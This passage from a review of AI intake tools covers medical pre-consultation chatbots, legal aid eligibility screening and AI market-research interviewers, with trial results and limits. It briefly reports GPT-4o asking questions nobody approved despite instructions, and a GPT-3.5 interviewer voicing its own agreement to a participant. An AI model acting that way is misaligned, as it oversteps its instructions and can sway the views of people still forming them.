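*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these trials with real patients, tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go straight to a specialist without seeing a family doctor. PreA asked about symptoms and medical history, then wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or join a comparison group that saw the specialist as usual, and analysed results for 2,069 of them.

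Specialists spent 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA without help and 4.41 minutes with those who had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Reading the report took about 15 seconds. Help from staff made no significant difference, so most patients apparently managed the chatbot by themselves. Patients who had used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the specialist, rating this 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who had not used it.

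Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA beforehand, so their total time answering questions rose from 4.4 minutes to more than 6.5. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) describes the time saving as partly a transfer of effort to patients. That may be worthwhile in a crowded hospital if patients are waiting anyway, but Basu points out that a three-minute consultation is not obviously better than a four-minute one.

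Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping them to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports. This is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence about PreA's questions. The usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any account of the symptoms would have scored higher. A one-page form might have done so too, but no group filled one in.

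Basu thinks the trial's most important limitation is that the patients and specialists who gave these ratings could tell whether PreA was involved, which may have raised the scores. The trial also didn't measure whether patients got the right diagnosis or came to harm. Tao and colleagues did compare some of PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The medical histories agreed in 65.8% of cases, and outright disagreement was rare, but many of the notes were blank. Agreement also doesn't show that either account was complete, since the specialist had read PreA's report first.

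PreA ran on GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even when the trial began. A stronger model might ask better questions. Whichever model is used, the main uncertainty is whether the benefit came from a conversation or simply from collecting a history in advance.

Sorin and Klang describe two smaller studies with real patients. At a spine clinic, a chatbot called Spine-GPT produced more complete histories on an 18-item checklist, but the researchers didn't assign patients at random. At a children's emergency department, 31 patients or carers gave histories to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. Doctors liked the summaries but found that details of earlier visits were missing. As with Direct File's PINs, the hospital could have taken some of those details from its own records instead of asking the family.

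### The concern that never comes up

A chatbot can collect a full history of one complaint and still miss the one that worries the patient most. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patients and doctors gave different accounts of the main complaint in about a third of cases. Patients typically named two symptoms, while doctors named one.

One prepared question may reduce the problem. Another study they cite assigned 20 family doctors to ask patients whether they had either "something else" or "anything else" to discuss. The doctors who asked about "something else" left fewer concerns unaddressed than they had before, and their visits didn't get longer. Both of the catch-all questions in Li and colleagues' list used "anything else", so changing "anything" to "something" might have helped all three groups. A question like this has fixed wording but lets patients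 raise any concern, and it works as well on a form as in a chat.

Sorin and Klang suggest that a chatbot ask about other concerns before it goes into detail on the first. In their example, a patient describes a rash and then mentions that she has been short of breath since the morning. The chatbot should alert staff to the breathing problem immediately, before asking more about the rash. NHS Pathways similarly begins with breathing for every caller.

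Sorin and Klang also propose a trial that would measure missed concerns directly. Researchers would first ask patients privately what they hoped to discuss, without sharing the answers with the chatbot. They would then count the patients whose main concern was missing or misstated in the chatbot's summary. A comparison group could fill in a short form, and doctors would receive the forms at the same point as the other group's summaries. The trial would also have to count people who abandoned the chat, since they may include those who found it hardest to explain what was wrong. The private list would still be an imperfect standard, because some patients think of another concern only once they are talking to the doctor.

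## Legal aid intake that mixes fixed questions with free text

Legal aid organizations give free legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* (Glover, 2025) reports that US organizations with federal funding turn away at least half of the requests they receive. Legal aid organizations decide whom to help through an interview called intake, usually by telephone. The interviewer has to find out whether the applicant qualifies, what kind of legal problem she has, and how urgent it is. At one Virginia organization, callers can wait up to two hours for this interview, according to Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*.

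Fixed questions work well for income, household size, county and immigration status, because applicants mostly know the answers and the limits are numbers or short lists. But each organization also has its own rules about which cases it takes. One in Missouri accepts security deposit disputes only above $300, and others consider how severe a repair problem is. An organization can have more than 30 of these rules, and they change as grants begin and end.

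The legal problem is harder to ask about because people rarely know its legal name. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) cites a study in which only 29% of people with a legal problem recognized it as legal. Someone who has trouble getting disability benefits would have to know that lawyers file this under "Administrative Law". In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026), one of the two recalls an early client who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. No menu of legal problems would have listed that complaint, but after enough questions it emerged that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and she got a restraining order.

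A free description lets a person start but leaves gaps. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 Chinese undergraduates two minutes to read about a real civil case, then asked them to describe it from memory as if they were the person suing. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details and the other eight included 68.1%, in descriptions of similar length. Legal training seems to have helped the law students choose what to mention, or perhaps what to remember.

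### Missouri Tenant Help

The Missouri Tenant Help website combines fixed questions with a free-text description. Its developers built the intake interview in Docassemble, free software for making guided interviews, which ask questions screen by screen and can fill in legal forms from the answers. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes how the site works for four legal aid organizations.

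A tenant may hear about the site while waiting on hold. The interview takes about five minutes on a phone. Ordinary code checks where she lives and whether she meets the federal requirements, and then the site asks her to describe her problem without giving her name or other identifying details. Docassemble sends the description to a language model, GPT-4-turbo in the original version, together with the local organization's rules about which cases it takes. The developers left these rules as the organizations wrote them. The model must reply that the tenant qualifies, that she does not, or that it needs to ask a follow-up question, and it can ask up to ten.

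A tenant who types "I got kicked out of my house" may mean that her landlord changed the locks without going to court, or that a court ordered her to leave. These are different legal problems, and an organization may accept one and not the other. In an example from the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* (2025), the model's follow-up question is whether her landlord gave her formal notice or involved the court. That question fits only if she has a landlord, which is a reasonable assumption on a website for tenants. If her boyfriend owns the house and threw her out, she needs a different question.

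At the end, the site tells her whether she probably qualifies. It also warns her that the AI can be wrong and gives her the organization's telephone number, so she can apply regardless of what the model predicts.

### Wrongful refusals

Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models on 48 cases, made by applying three organizations' rules to each of 16 invented tenant problems. They decided in advance whether the right first reply in each case was to accept, refuse or ask a question. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 39 of 48 right and an F1 score of 0.82.

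F1 combines two measures. For refusals, precision is the share of the model's refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of the cases it should have refused that it did refuse. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For refusals, GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.76, which give an F1 of 0.84. These scores imply that it refused 20 cases, 19 of them correctly, when it should have refused 25. The overall score of 0.82 is an average over the three kinds of reply, weighted by how many cases called for each.

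F1 does not measure how much harm each error does. If the model wrongly accepts an applicant, that person may waste hours in a telephone queue before someone corrects the mistake. A wrong refusal may never be discovered, because the applicant may never call. Across all 384 replies, the models made 83 needless requests for more information and 49 wrong acceptances, but only 3 wrong refusals.

The precision scores show that all three wrong refusals came from the two models with the highest overall F1, one from GPT-4-turbo and two from GPT-4o-mini. The other six models avoided this error mainly by refusing few people. They correctly refused only 7 to 11 of the 25 cases that didn't qualify, so they would have shortened the queue less. An organization choosing a model should therefore count wrong refusals separately, then look at how many ineligible callers the model would spare a long wait.

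The test has other limits. ChatGPT drafted the tenants' problems. Steenhuis and Westermann had refined their instructions on GPT-4-turbo, which may explain why that model beat newer ones. All eight models are now old. Steenhuis was also testing the kind of product his own group makes, since it builds intake systems for legal aid organizations.

In a smaller test of whole conversations, Steenhuis and Westermann played tenants who gave out information a little at a time, and a supervising attorney reviewed 11 transcripts. He judged the result correct in 73% of them and thought the model had missed useful questions in 63%, yet he gave the tool full marks for satisfaction. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that he wanted enough detail to decide whether to represent the tenant, whereas the tool was only supposed to decide whether the tenant should go on to a full interview. Some of the questions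 he thought were missing may therefore have been unnecessary for the tool's task.

### Sorting problems in Oregon

The Oregon State Bar receives about 100,000 inquiries a year from people looking for a lawyer. Its referral service uses a program called FETCH to sort people's descriptions of their problems into 244 legal categories. Three inexpensive language models, a keyword search and an older classifier each suggest categories, and FETCH combines their votes. If the result is too uncertain, the models draft follow-up questions. When someone wrote "I am getting kicked out", FETCH produced three questions to find out whether this was an eviction or something else. Applicants answer on a form, with tick boxes where possible, instead of in a chat.

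FETCH sorts problems well, scoring 97.4% on 419 real inquiries. The much more expensive GPT-5 scored 96.7% working alone, a difference of about three inquiries. FETCH could offer two categories for each inquiry and got half credit if only the broad group was right. The bar's staff had also labelled about 300 of the inquiries using only the 15 broad groups, so most of the test was easier than choosing among 244 categories.

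Asking good questions proved harder. Steenhuis and Harvey showed an early version to seven employees of the Oregon State Bar, who tried it with their own inquiries. The employees complained about unexplained abbreviations, duplicate questions, requests for information they had already given, and questions that would not help to choose a category, such as whether the person wanted a lawyer. Steenhuis and Harvey turned these complaints into a rubric with two criteria, relevance and readability. A relevant question asks for new information that would improve the classification, and a readable one uses common words and simple grammar.

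They then rewrote the models' instructions twice. The second revision included examples of what to avoid, such as asking "Is this about a security deposit?" after someone has complained that a landlord won't return one. GPT-5-nano, a cheap model that also helped write the questions, judged the results against the rubric. It passed 83% of them with the original instructions and 90% after the second revision.

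An experienced attorney did not see the improvement that the automated judge found in the second revision. She compared 146 pairs of question sets and preferred the first revision 79 times and the second 64 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She said that most of the time she liked neither set.

The bar's staff were much happier after Steenhuis and Harvey replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5 for drafting and merging questions, at a projected extra cost of $300 a year. This is only their impression, since Steenhuis and Harvey have not yet systematically compared the two models' questions.

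Cheap models are probably better at sorting applicants' problems into categories than at writing questions, because sorting only requires a choice from a list, and a vote can cancel one model's mistake. Merging three poor questions doesn't produce a good one. To write a useful question, a model has to work out which missing fact would change the category, check that the applicant hasn't already supplied it, and phrase the question for someone under stress.

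Stronger models still have trouble asking useful questions. Zhang and colleagues told ten models to ask about incomplete accounts of Chinese civil cases. They counted a question as useful if it concerned the point in dispute and could be answered from the known facts. In 26% of cases, Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten, asked no useful questions in two attempts.

Besides wasting time, bad questions may make a model's predictions worse. In another test, Zhang and colleagues had models predict the court's decisions and scored the predictions with a form of kappa, the measure of agreement used for the chest-pain histories. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 without asking anything, 0.557 after questions that brought out the missing facts, and 0.386 after questions that did not. The researchers constructed these dialogues in advance, so the effect could differ in real conversations.

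### When FETCH failed to ask about abuse

Steenhuis and Harvey wrote 200 short scenarios, with the help of a language model, to test whether FETCH's questions brought out decisive facts. Each scenario had an opening message and a hidden fact that should move the case to another category. In one, a woman says she wants to separate from her partner after many disagreements. The hidden fact is that her partner has cut off her access to their bank account, which makes this a domestic violence case.

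FETCH, by then using GPT-5, asked a question that would bring out the hidden fact in 138 scenarios, or 69%. The results varied greatly by subject:

| What the hidden fact would settle | Scenarios in which FETCH asked (of 20) | Share correctly sorted once FETCH knew |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk-driving charge or driving-licence problem | 20 | 90% |
| Tenant or landlord | 19 | 95% |
| Injury at work or elsewhere | 19 | 26% |
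| Criminal case or restraining order | 19 | 16% |
| Bankruptcy or debt collection | 9 | 89% |
| Ordinary employment dispute or agency hearing | 4 | 0% |
| Ordinary separation or domestic violence | 2 | 100% |

FETCH nearly always asked the right question about injuries but often didn't use the answer properly. It almost never asked about domestic violence, though it used the answer correctly both times it did. More follow-up questions would therefore do little for the injury cases, but one prepared question could help a great deal in the domestic violence cases. Family law experts already recommend asking everyone about abuse, and Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed sets of questions for subjects people may be reluctant to raise.

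Steenhuis and Harvey emphasize that the answers corrected 18 wrong classifications and made only 4 right ones wrong. But in 26 other scenarios, FETCH received the hidden fact and kept its original category. It both asked the right question and reached the expected category in only 90 of the 200 scenarios. This result may be optimistic, because the test supplied the hidden fact whenever a question called for it. A real person might not tell a web form about abuse, particularly if her partner can see the screen.

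### A prototype in San Bernardino

Stanford students worked with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, California, to build an intake chatbot for housing cases. It began with fixed questions about eligibility, then invited the tenant to describe what was happening and asked follow-up questions. Staff received a summary and the full transcript, and a person made the decision. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot agreed with human experts about eligibility roughly 90% of the time in a test on 16 invented cases.

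The intake tool never turned away an eligible tenant. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the students designed it to pass doubtful cases to staff and never to refuse anyone itself. The Missouri models had to choose between accepting, refusing and asking, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Early versions of the chatbot sometimes failed to ask whether the tenant had received court papers or had a hearing date. These facts largely determine how urgent an eviction is, and Ruth, who hadn't opened her letter from the court, might not have mentioned them herself. The students added guidance until the chatbot asked about both consistently, which in effect put two fixed topics back into the free part of the interview.

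The chatbot also asked for information that users had already given. After one test user said she had an eviction hearing on 1 April, an early version asked whether there was a court date. In another case, a tenant faced eviction and had mould in her home. The summary covered the eviction but didn't mention that the mould might give her a claim against the landlord.

Another test user was facing eviction and also had a dispute with a roommate, who was their partner. The chatbot asked about both problems, and the students thought this made the interview unfocused. They suggest telling it to stick to housing and perhaps flag other problems for later. But because FETCH so rarely asked about abuse, a short safety question would be worth asking before the chatbot returns to the eviction.

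The simulated interviews took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with about 15 for a typical telephone intake. Frightened people typing on a phone might take longer.

### The case for a fixed script

A script gives every applicant the same questions and applies the same rules to the answers. This matters when an organization is rationing help, because two tenants with the same facts should get the same result even if one writes better. A language model doesn't guarantee this. In the headache experiment, two people described similar symptoms to the same model, and it advised only one of them to seek emergency care.

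The Missouri test suggests another source of unequal treatment. GPT-4-turbo's F1 was 0.94 with the rules from eastern Missouri and 0.69 with those from central Missouri. Steenhuis and Westermann think the way the rules were written may have contributed. With only 16 cases for each organization, the gap is uncertain, but a tenant's chance of an accurate answer may depend on how clearly her local office writes its internal rules.

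Human interviewers don't treat everyone alike either. A new employee working from a long guide may turn away someone who fits an exception. In Missouri, the researchers marked a Kansas City tenant with a support animal as ineligible because they had overlooked a rule that accepts people at risk of eviction before a case reaches court. GPT-4-turbo exposed the mistake. A model can therefore apply an exception that a script would miss if its designer forgot to include it.

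Scripts have a clearer advantage in auditing. If a script rejects an applicant because her income is above the limit, a reviewer can find the rule and check the figure, much as Direct File's fact graph lets engineers trace a result to its facts. Programmers can also test incomes just above and below the limit. A language model can generate a reason for its answer, but the reason may not describe what produced the answer, and a new version of the model may answer differently. The organization would have to rerun its test cases whenever the model or the rules change.

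Models don't always follow instructions. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o was told to ask only for what was missing from short legal texts. For letters to a landlord, it found every gap but also asked how the tenant had contacted the landlord and whether the landlord had replied. These questions were sensible, but nobody had approved them. The model did worse with an employment contract whose wording was fixed. It asked for all the missing details, but only one of the five finished contracts followed the instructions. Ordinary software that inserts answers into a template would be safer for filling in the contract.

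Stanford's later projects relied more on rules. Hagan and Al Haider (2026), in *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, advise developers to start with as little AI as possible and add it only where simpler methods fail. Two of their five student teams used no language model for their core logic. Another team tried to find legal defects in eviction notices by matching patterns in the text, but accuracy stalled at around 20%. It got more promising results from a language model given a written test for each defect. The model had to quote the words in the notice that supported its finding, so a lawyer could check them.

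A fourth team's chatbot interviewed tenants with disabilities and drafted letters to their landlords. After a long conversation, it could write a polished letter that omitted an early request, such as permission to keep a support animal. The team then had the chatbot save each fact in a structured record as the tenant mentioned it and write the letter from that record. Tenants can still talk freely, and staff can see which facts are recorded and which are missing.

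None of the five tools was ready for wide release by the summer of 2026. One of them, a housing hotline, has to cover more than 100 questions, some of which may be unnecessary. When staff in San Bernardino wrote down their intake rules for the earlier chatbot, they noticed questions in their own interview that they might be able to drop.

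## AI interviewers asking about preferences and customer needs

An office can check Ruth's income against a payslip, but it has nowhere to look up whether she wants to keep her flat. She may not have decided yet. If she decides during the interview, the questions may influence her, and another interviewer might record a different wish.

Companies have a similar problem when they ask customers what they want from a product. Some now use AI interviewers, language models that ask open questions and write follow-ups based on the answers. How much to trust the results depends partly on how easily a question can change a customer's preferences.

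### When the question changes the preference

Two ways of asking about the same options can produce opposite preferences. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
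- **Long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

On average, each bet wins 9 chips. When players had to choose one, they split about evenly. When they were asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. For most of these players, an interviewer who asked only "Which would you rather have?" would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who asked only "What is each worth to you?"

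The likely reason is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amount a bet could win. When experimenters replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%. They didn't disappear, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect because it contradicts the standard assumption that people have settled preferences and act on them. Two of them, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit the finding but reproduced it. Later experiments did eliminate the effect, but only in artificial markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ruth will make her decision once, without that practice.

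The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, Ruth might say that staying near her bakery matters more than saving money, yet name a small sum when asked how much extra rent she would pay to stay.

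Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, particularly when the decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, such as one about a job, a home or surgery. Simon and colleagues (2008) likewise note that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them as they decide. But interviewers don't create every preference, and someone who has hated mushrooms for thirty years will probably say so however the question is worded.

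Slovic and two colleagues thought the designer of an environmental survey should work like an architect, helping people build a defensible view, because they may not already have a finished one. An AI interviewer could apply this by asking about an important preference in two ways and pointing out any conflict. If Ruth says that staying matters most but that she would pay almost nothing for it, the interviewer should tell her that these answers seem to conflict before the office records either one.

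Constructed preferences also make interviews hard to evaluate. Researchers have no record of the person's preferences to check against, so they usually test whether an interview predicts what the person chooses afterwards. This test is sensible, but a person who forms a preference during the interview may stick to it when choosing a few minutes later, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the preference existed before the interview.

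### GATE: five minutes of questions from GPT-4

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks a person about their preferences, and a model then uses the transcript to predict that person's choices. The test used GPT-4 for both steps.

The 388 participants had up to five minutes each on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 questioned them in one of three ways:

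- It asked open questions, such as which online communities they took part in and what drew them there.
- It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health and wellness.
- It made up examples for them to judge, such as an article about yoga and mental health, or an email address with a plus sign in it.

Other participants wrote a paragraph of instructions describing their preferences, without questions from GPT-4. For articles, two more groups rated items from an existing news collection. Each combination of subject and method had 19 to 31 participants.

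People could type any answer to the yes-or-no questions, so the questions were not fully closed. When GPT-4 asked one participant about political articles, they said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read about it, an answer that a form with only two boxes would have only partly recorded.

To score the methods, the researchers had participants judge a new set of articles, situations or addresses. GPT-4 used each transcript to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each item. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers then subtracted the score GPT-4 got without any information about the person. They repeated this for the transcript as it stood after each minute, plotted the improvement against time, and took the area under the curve. If two methods improved predictions by the same amount after five minutes,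 the one that reached that improvement sooner scored higher.

Yes-or-no questions beat self-written instructions on all three subjects, although for the loaf of bread there were too few participants to rule out chance. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they were significantly better than having people rate existing items. People generally found answering yes-or-no questions or judging examples less mentally demanding than writing instructions.

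For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' own written instructions than with no information. This may be noise, but some participants had written rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". That person had probably never needed a rule for email addresses before and wrote down the endings that came to mind. An assistant that took the instruction literally would have rejected every .edu address.

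People also overestimated how complete their instructions were. Participants rated how well they had covered their preferences on a seven-point scale. After they saw the test items, their average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the loaf of bread. Most AI assistants rely on this kind of self-written description.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed what people wanted. For each test item, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing instructions, and the shares were similar. This shows that GPT-4 did not push everyone in the same direction, but it could still have moved some people towards yes and others towards no. The comparison group had also just spent several minutes putting its preferences into words, so the comparison included nobody who judged the items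 without doing this first. While judging the items, participants could also look back at what they had said. The researchers told them to follow their intuition instead, but couldn't verify that they did.

A larger gap is that nobody answered a prepared list of written questions. The closest thing to a structured interview was one of the groups that rated existing articles, which saw items from 15 clusters in rotation regardless of earlier answers. Open questions worked better than that method, but they also let people explain themselves, as well as adapting to earlier answers. GATE therefore shows that questions can help people who would otherwise write their own instructions, but not that the questions need to adapt.

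### Fixed and improvised follow-up questions

Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation more directly in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*. Each of 399 employees of a large technology company talked with one of three chatbots about the values AI systems should have. All three chatbots asked prepared main questions and followed each with exactly two follow-up questions. The simplest chatbot always asked people to elaborate and give an example. The other two used a language model to write their follow-ups, and one of them also summarized the conversation at the end so that the person could correct the summary.

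People preferred the improvised follow-ups. Average satisfaction on an 11-point scale was 5.2 with the fixed follow-ups, and 6.7 and 7.1 with the two language-model versions. But people in all three groups wrote about 250 words on average. Two researchers read a sample of 39 conversations, divided by topic into 117 parts, and found no significant difference in how relevant, clear or specific the answers were. Answers in all three groups were mostly clear and relevant, but only 32% of the parts contained the person's reasons and only 22% a concrete example behind them.

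The language model's requests for examples often steered people away from their own lives, for instance by asking how AI systems in general could better promote human autonomy. It also sometimes gave its own opinion, telling one participant "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias" before asking the next question. Any interviewer trying to sound attentive risks doing this, and the risk is serious if people are still forming their views.

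The study is mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5, a language model that is now very old. Its design is still useful because every group got the same number of follow-up questions. When an AI interviewer asks more questions than the alternative, a better result may come from the extra questions rather than from tailoring them to the person.

### Customers who need new windows

That problem affects the most thorough comparison so far, by Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. Working with a large North American building-products company, they interviewed fairly well-off homeowners about buying windows and doors. They randomly assigned people to an AI interviewer (139 interviews analysed) or to fixed open questions on the same platform (154 analysed). Professional interviewers spoke to another 24 people,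 recruited separately from the same online pool.

Everyone answered aloud. The AI interviewer, which ran on GPT-5.1, had a list of themes for each part of the interview and wrote its own questions to cover them, which made the intake a hybrid. People in the fixed-question group saw one question for each part and recorded one answer. Recent buyers, for instance, got a single question about what had triggered the need, what research they did, who was involved, what options they considered, how they narrowed them down, and how they felt about the decision.

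The groups differ in size because the researchers gave each method the same budget of about $5,000. A professional interviewer cost about $150 for half an hour, and missed appointments reduced the number of these interviews from the planned 30 to 24.

| | AI interviewer | Fixed open questions | Professional interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 139 | 154 | 24 |
| Average time the customer spoke | 8.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
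| Different needs found in total | 238 | 188 | 109 |
| Different needs found in 24 interviews | about 112 | about 76 | 109 |
| Cost per need found | $19 | $27 | $36 |

A "need" here means a benefit the customer wants, such as confidence that the installers will do a good job. A language model extracted the needs from each transcript, and software grouped similar ones, which left 252 across all the interviews. Per interview, the AI interviewer found about as many needs as the professionals did and nearly 50% more than the fixed questions did. It found the most needs for the money because it cost much less than a professional.

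The total of 252 is probably too high because it counts similar needs separately. The ten needs mentioned most often include "Access to affordable window and door replacement options", "Cost-efficient window and door replacements" and two more about cost-effectiveness. A customer who talks for twice as long has more chances to express the same wish in different words. Of the 52 needs that came up only with the AI interviewer, the most common was a preference for balancing quality and price, which is not very surprising. The AI interviewer may well have found more needs than the fixed questions did, but we can't know how many more without merging the duplicates. The count also treats every need as equally valuable, as measures of coverage usually do.

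People also covered more themes with the AI interviewer. When discussing the purchase, they touched on 7.3 of 9 themes, compared with 5.9 for the fixed questions, and they generally covered more themes even when Deng and colleagues allowed for the length of their answers. A weakness of this measure is that it scores the interviews against a list of themes the AI interviewer had been given. The count of needs avoids this problem because it came from what customers said.

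It is harder to tell whether adapting the questions made the difference. People took about 30 turns with the AI interviewer and 8 with the fixed questions. In the one part of the interview where the platform limited the AI to three turns, the answers it got were no broader or deeper than those to the fixed question. A person trying to answer six questions in one recording can easily forget one. No group got a script that asked them one at a time, followed by "What else mattered to you?", which might have closed much of the gap.

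### Professional interviewers

The AI interviewer found as many needs per interview as the professionals did, but software that rates emotion in recorded speech scored customers as more positive, energetic and assertive when they spoke to a person. This may be partly because people who kept an appointment for a live interview were keener to talk than those who started an AI interview on the spot. The professionals got longer and deeper answers in the opening part of the interview, about how customers used and felt about their windows, while the AI covered more themes in the other three parts.

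Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared AI and human interviewers in typed interviews. They randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or human interviewer to discuss times when they had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but weren't experts, and the AI used a small model running on the researchers' own equipment. In about the same time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers and collected about 65% more text.

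Two coders rated the specificity of the answers on a five-point scale. They found no difference between the groups, but with so few students the true difference could be as large as three-quarters of a point. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. The researchers also discarded all four AI interviews from the first day, because the system repeated questions and in one case wrote long passages unrelated to the interview. These results suggest that an AI can replace a modestly trained interviewer for some purposes, provided somebody reads the first few transcripts.

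### Predicting reactions to advertisements

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the fuller AI interviews made it easier to predict what people would like. After the questions about windows, participants rated two mailed advertisements and two commercials, and ranked two sets of three marketing claims. The researchers then gave a language model what they knew about each person and had it answer in that person's place. Market researchers call such models digital twins, and companies already sell them.

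Twins based on the AI interviews were no better than twins based on the fixed questions. Their accuracy on the ratings was 74.3% and 74.2%, respectively. On this measure, 100% means identical ratings and 0% means opposite ends of the five-point scale, so the twins in both groups missed by about one point on average. Scores for the rankings could run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Both groups averaged about .34, roughly what a twin would score by swapping two neighbouring claims in every ranking.

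Twins given only a person's age, income, home and similar details were nearly as accurate as those given the full interview. In the AI group, these details alone gave 73.1% accuracy on the ratings, and the improvement from adding the full interview could be due to chance. In the fixed-question group, the improvement was statistically significant but only 1.6 points. The interview may not account for all of that, because the full twins also received answers to standard rating scales on traits such as price consciousness.

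Deng and colleagues offer two main explanations. First, the interviews may have lacked the relevant information. For example, a customer can describe her whole search for new windows without saying whether she likes handwritten lettering on an advertisement. Predictions were better when a person's stated reasons for a rating could be traced to something in the interview, which supports this explanation.

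Second, the twins may have reasoned differently from the people they represented. People tended to react quickly to what they saw, while the twins gave more analytical explanations, especially for the mailed advertisements and commercials. Twins whose reasoning resembled the person's made better predictions, but this is partly circular, since a twin that happens to choose the same favourite will probably give similar reasons for it. There is weaker evidence that the twins predicted badly because they were too analytical. How much more analytical a twin was than the person didn't significantly predict errors on the advertisements or commercials, where this difference was largest.

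A further test supports the first explanation. For the AI group, the researchers added the person's reaction to the other item of the same type, such as the other commercial:

| What the twin knew (AI interview group) | Accuracy on ratings | Agreement on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, home and similar details | 73.1% | .31 |
| Those details, the interview and the trait scales | 74.3% | .35 |
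| All of that and the person's reaction to one similar item | 78.7% | .37 |
| All of that and the person's own explanation for the item itself | 81.5% | .61 |

The person's reaction to one similar advertisement improved the ratings more than the half-hour interview had. It may mainly have indicated whether the person gives high or low scores, which would explain why it did little to improve the rankings. The last row isn't a real prediction, because the twin already had the person's reasons, but it shows how much remains unpredictable even with them.

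Deng and colleagues also suggest that interviews draw out people's considered accounts of past decisions, which help identify needs but reveal little about snap reactions. They haven't tested this, though it fits the research on constructed preferences. If a person forms part of her opinion of a commercial while watching it, an interview held beforehand could not have captured that part.

GATE had better results partly because its questions and its test items concerned the same thing. Asking people which articles they like helps a model predict whether they will like another. Deng and colleagues deliberately chose advertisements that had not come up in the interview. An adviser who wants to know whether Ruth would accept a particular flat should therefore probably show her the details of two or three real ones, as GATE did with its made-up examples. Her reactions may be more informative than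 another ten minutes discussing what home means to her. The choice of flats will also influence what she decides she wants, so it should include at least one that the adviser doesn't expect her to like.

### What Germans said about migration

In the migration interviews by Wuttke and colleagues, supporters of different parties emphasised different subjects and raised them in a different order. Supporters of the FDP, a pro-business party, typically began with the labour market, while supporters of Die Linke, on the left, began with humanitarian concerns and moved on to social cohesion. Researchers usually take what comes to mind first as a sign of what matters most to a person. A list of ready-made statements can't show what comes to mind first, because its designer has already chosen the order.

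In the conversations, people also raised subjects that the survey's designers might not have given much space. Government failure, social cohesion and border control came up more often than threats to German culture, which researchers have studied at length. The survey people took afterwards included every migration question from Germany's main election study, so it was reasonably thorough.

It was still a survey of mostly closed questions. A single open question, such as "What comes to mind when you think about migration?", might have revealed the same subjects in the same order at much lower cost. No group in the study answered one, so the results can't separate the value of conversation from the value of letting people use their own words.

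The conversations also brought out little personal experience. Claims and judgements made up just over half of what each party's supporters said, while anecdotes made up about a tenth and statistics less than 2%. Like the technology workers in the study by Cuevas and colleagues, most people gave opinions but said little about the experience behind them.

Everyone did the AI interview before the survey, so they marked their position on the scale after explaining their views for about ten minutes. Explaining their views may have changed some people's positions. Wuttke and colleagues recommend randomizing the order in future studies. Comparing the two orders would also show how much a conversation changes an opinion.

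### Who dropped out and who preferred the survey

The researchers assigned 1,039 people to the study and could analyse 571. Participants had to copy an identification number by hand, and about a quarter of the original group dropped out of the analysis because the researchers couldn't match their interviews to their surveys. We can learn little about AI interviews from this loss, except that one manual step can make many of them unusable.

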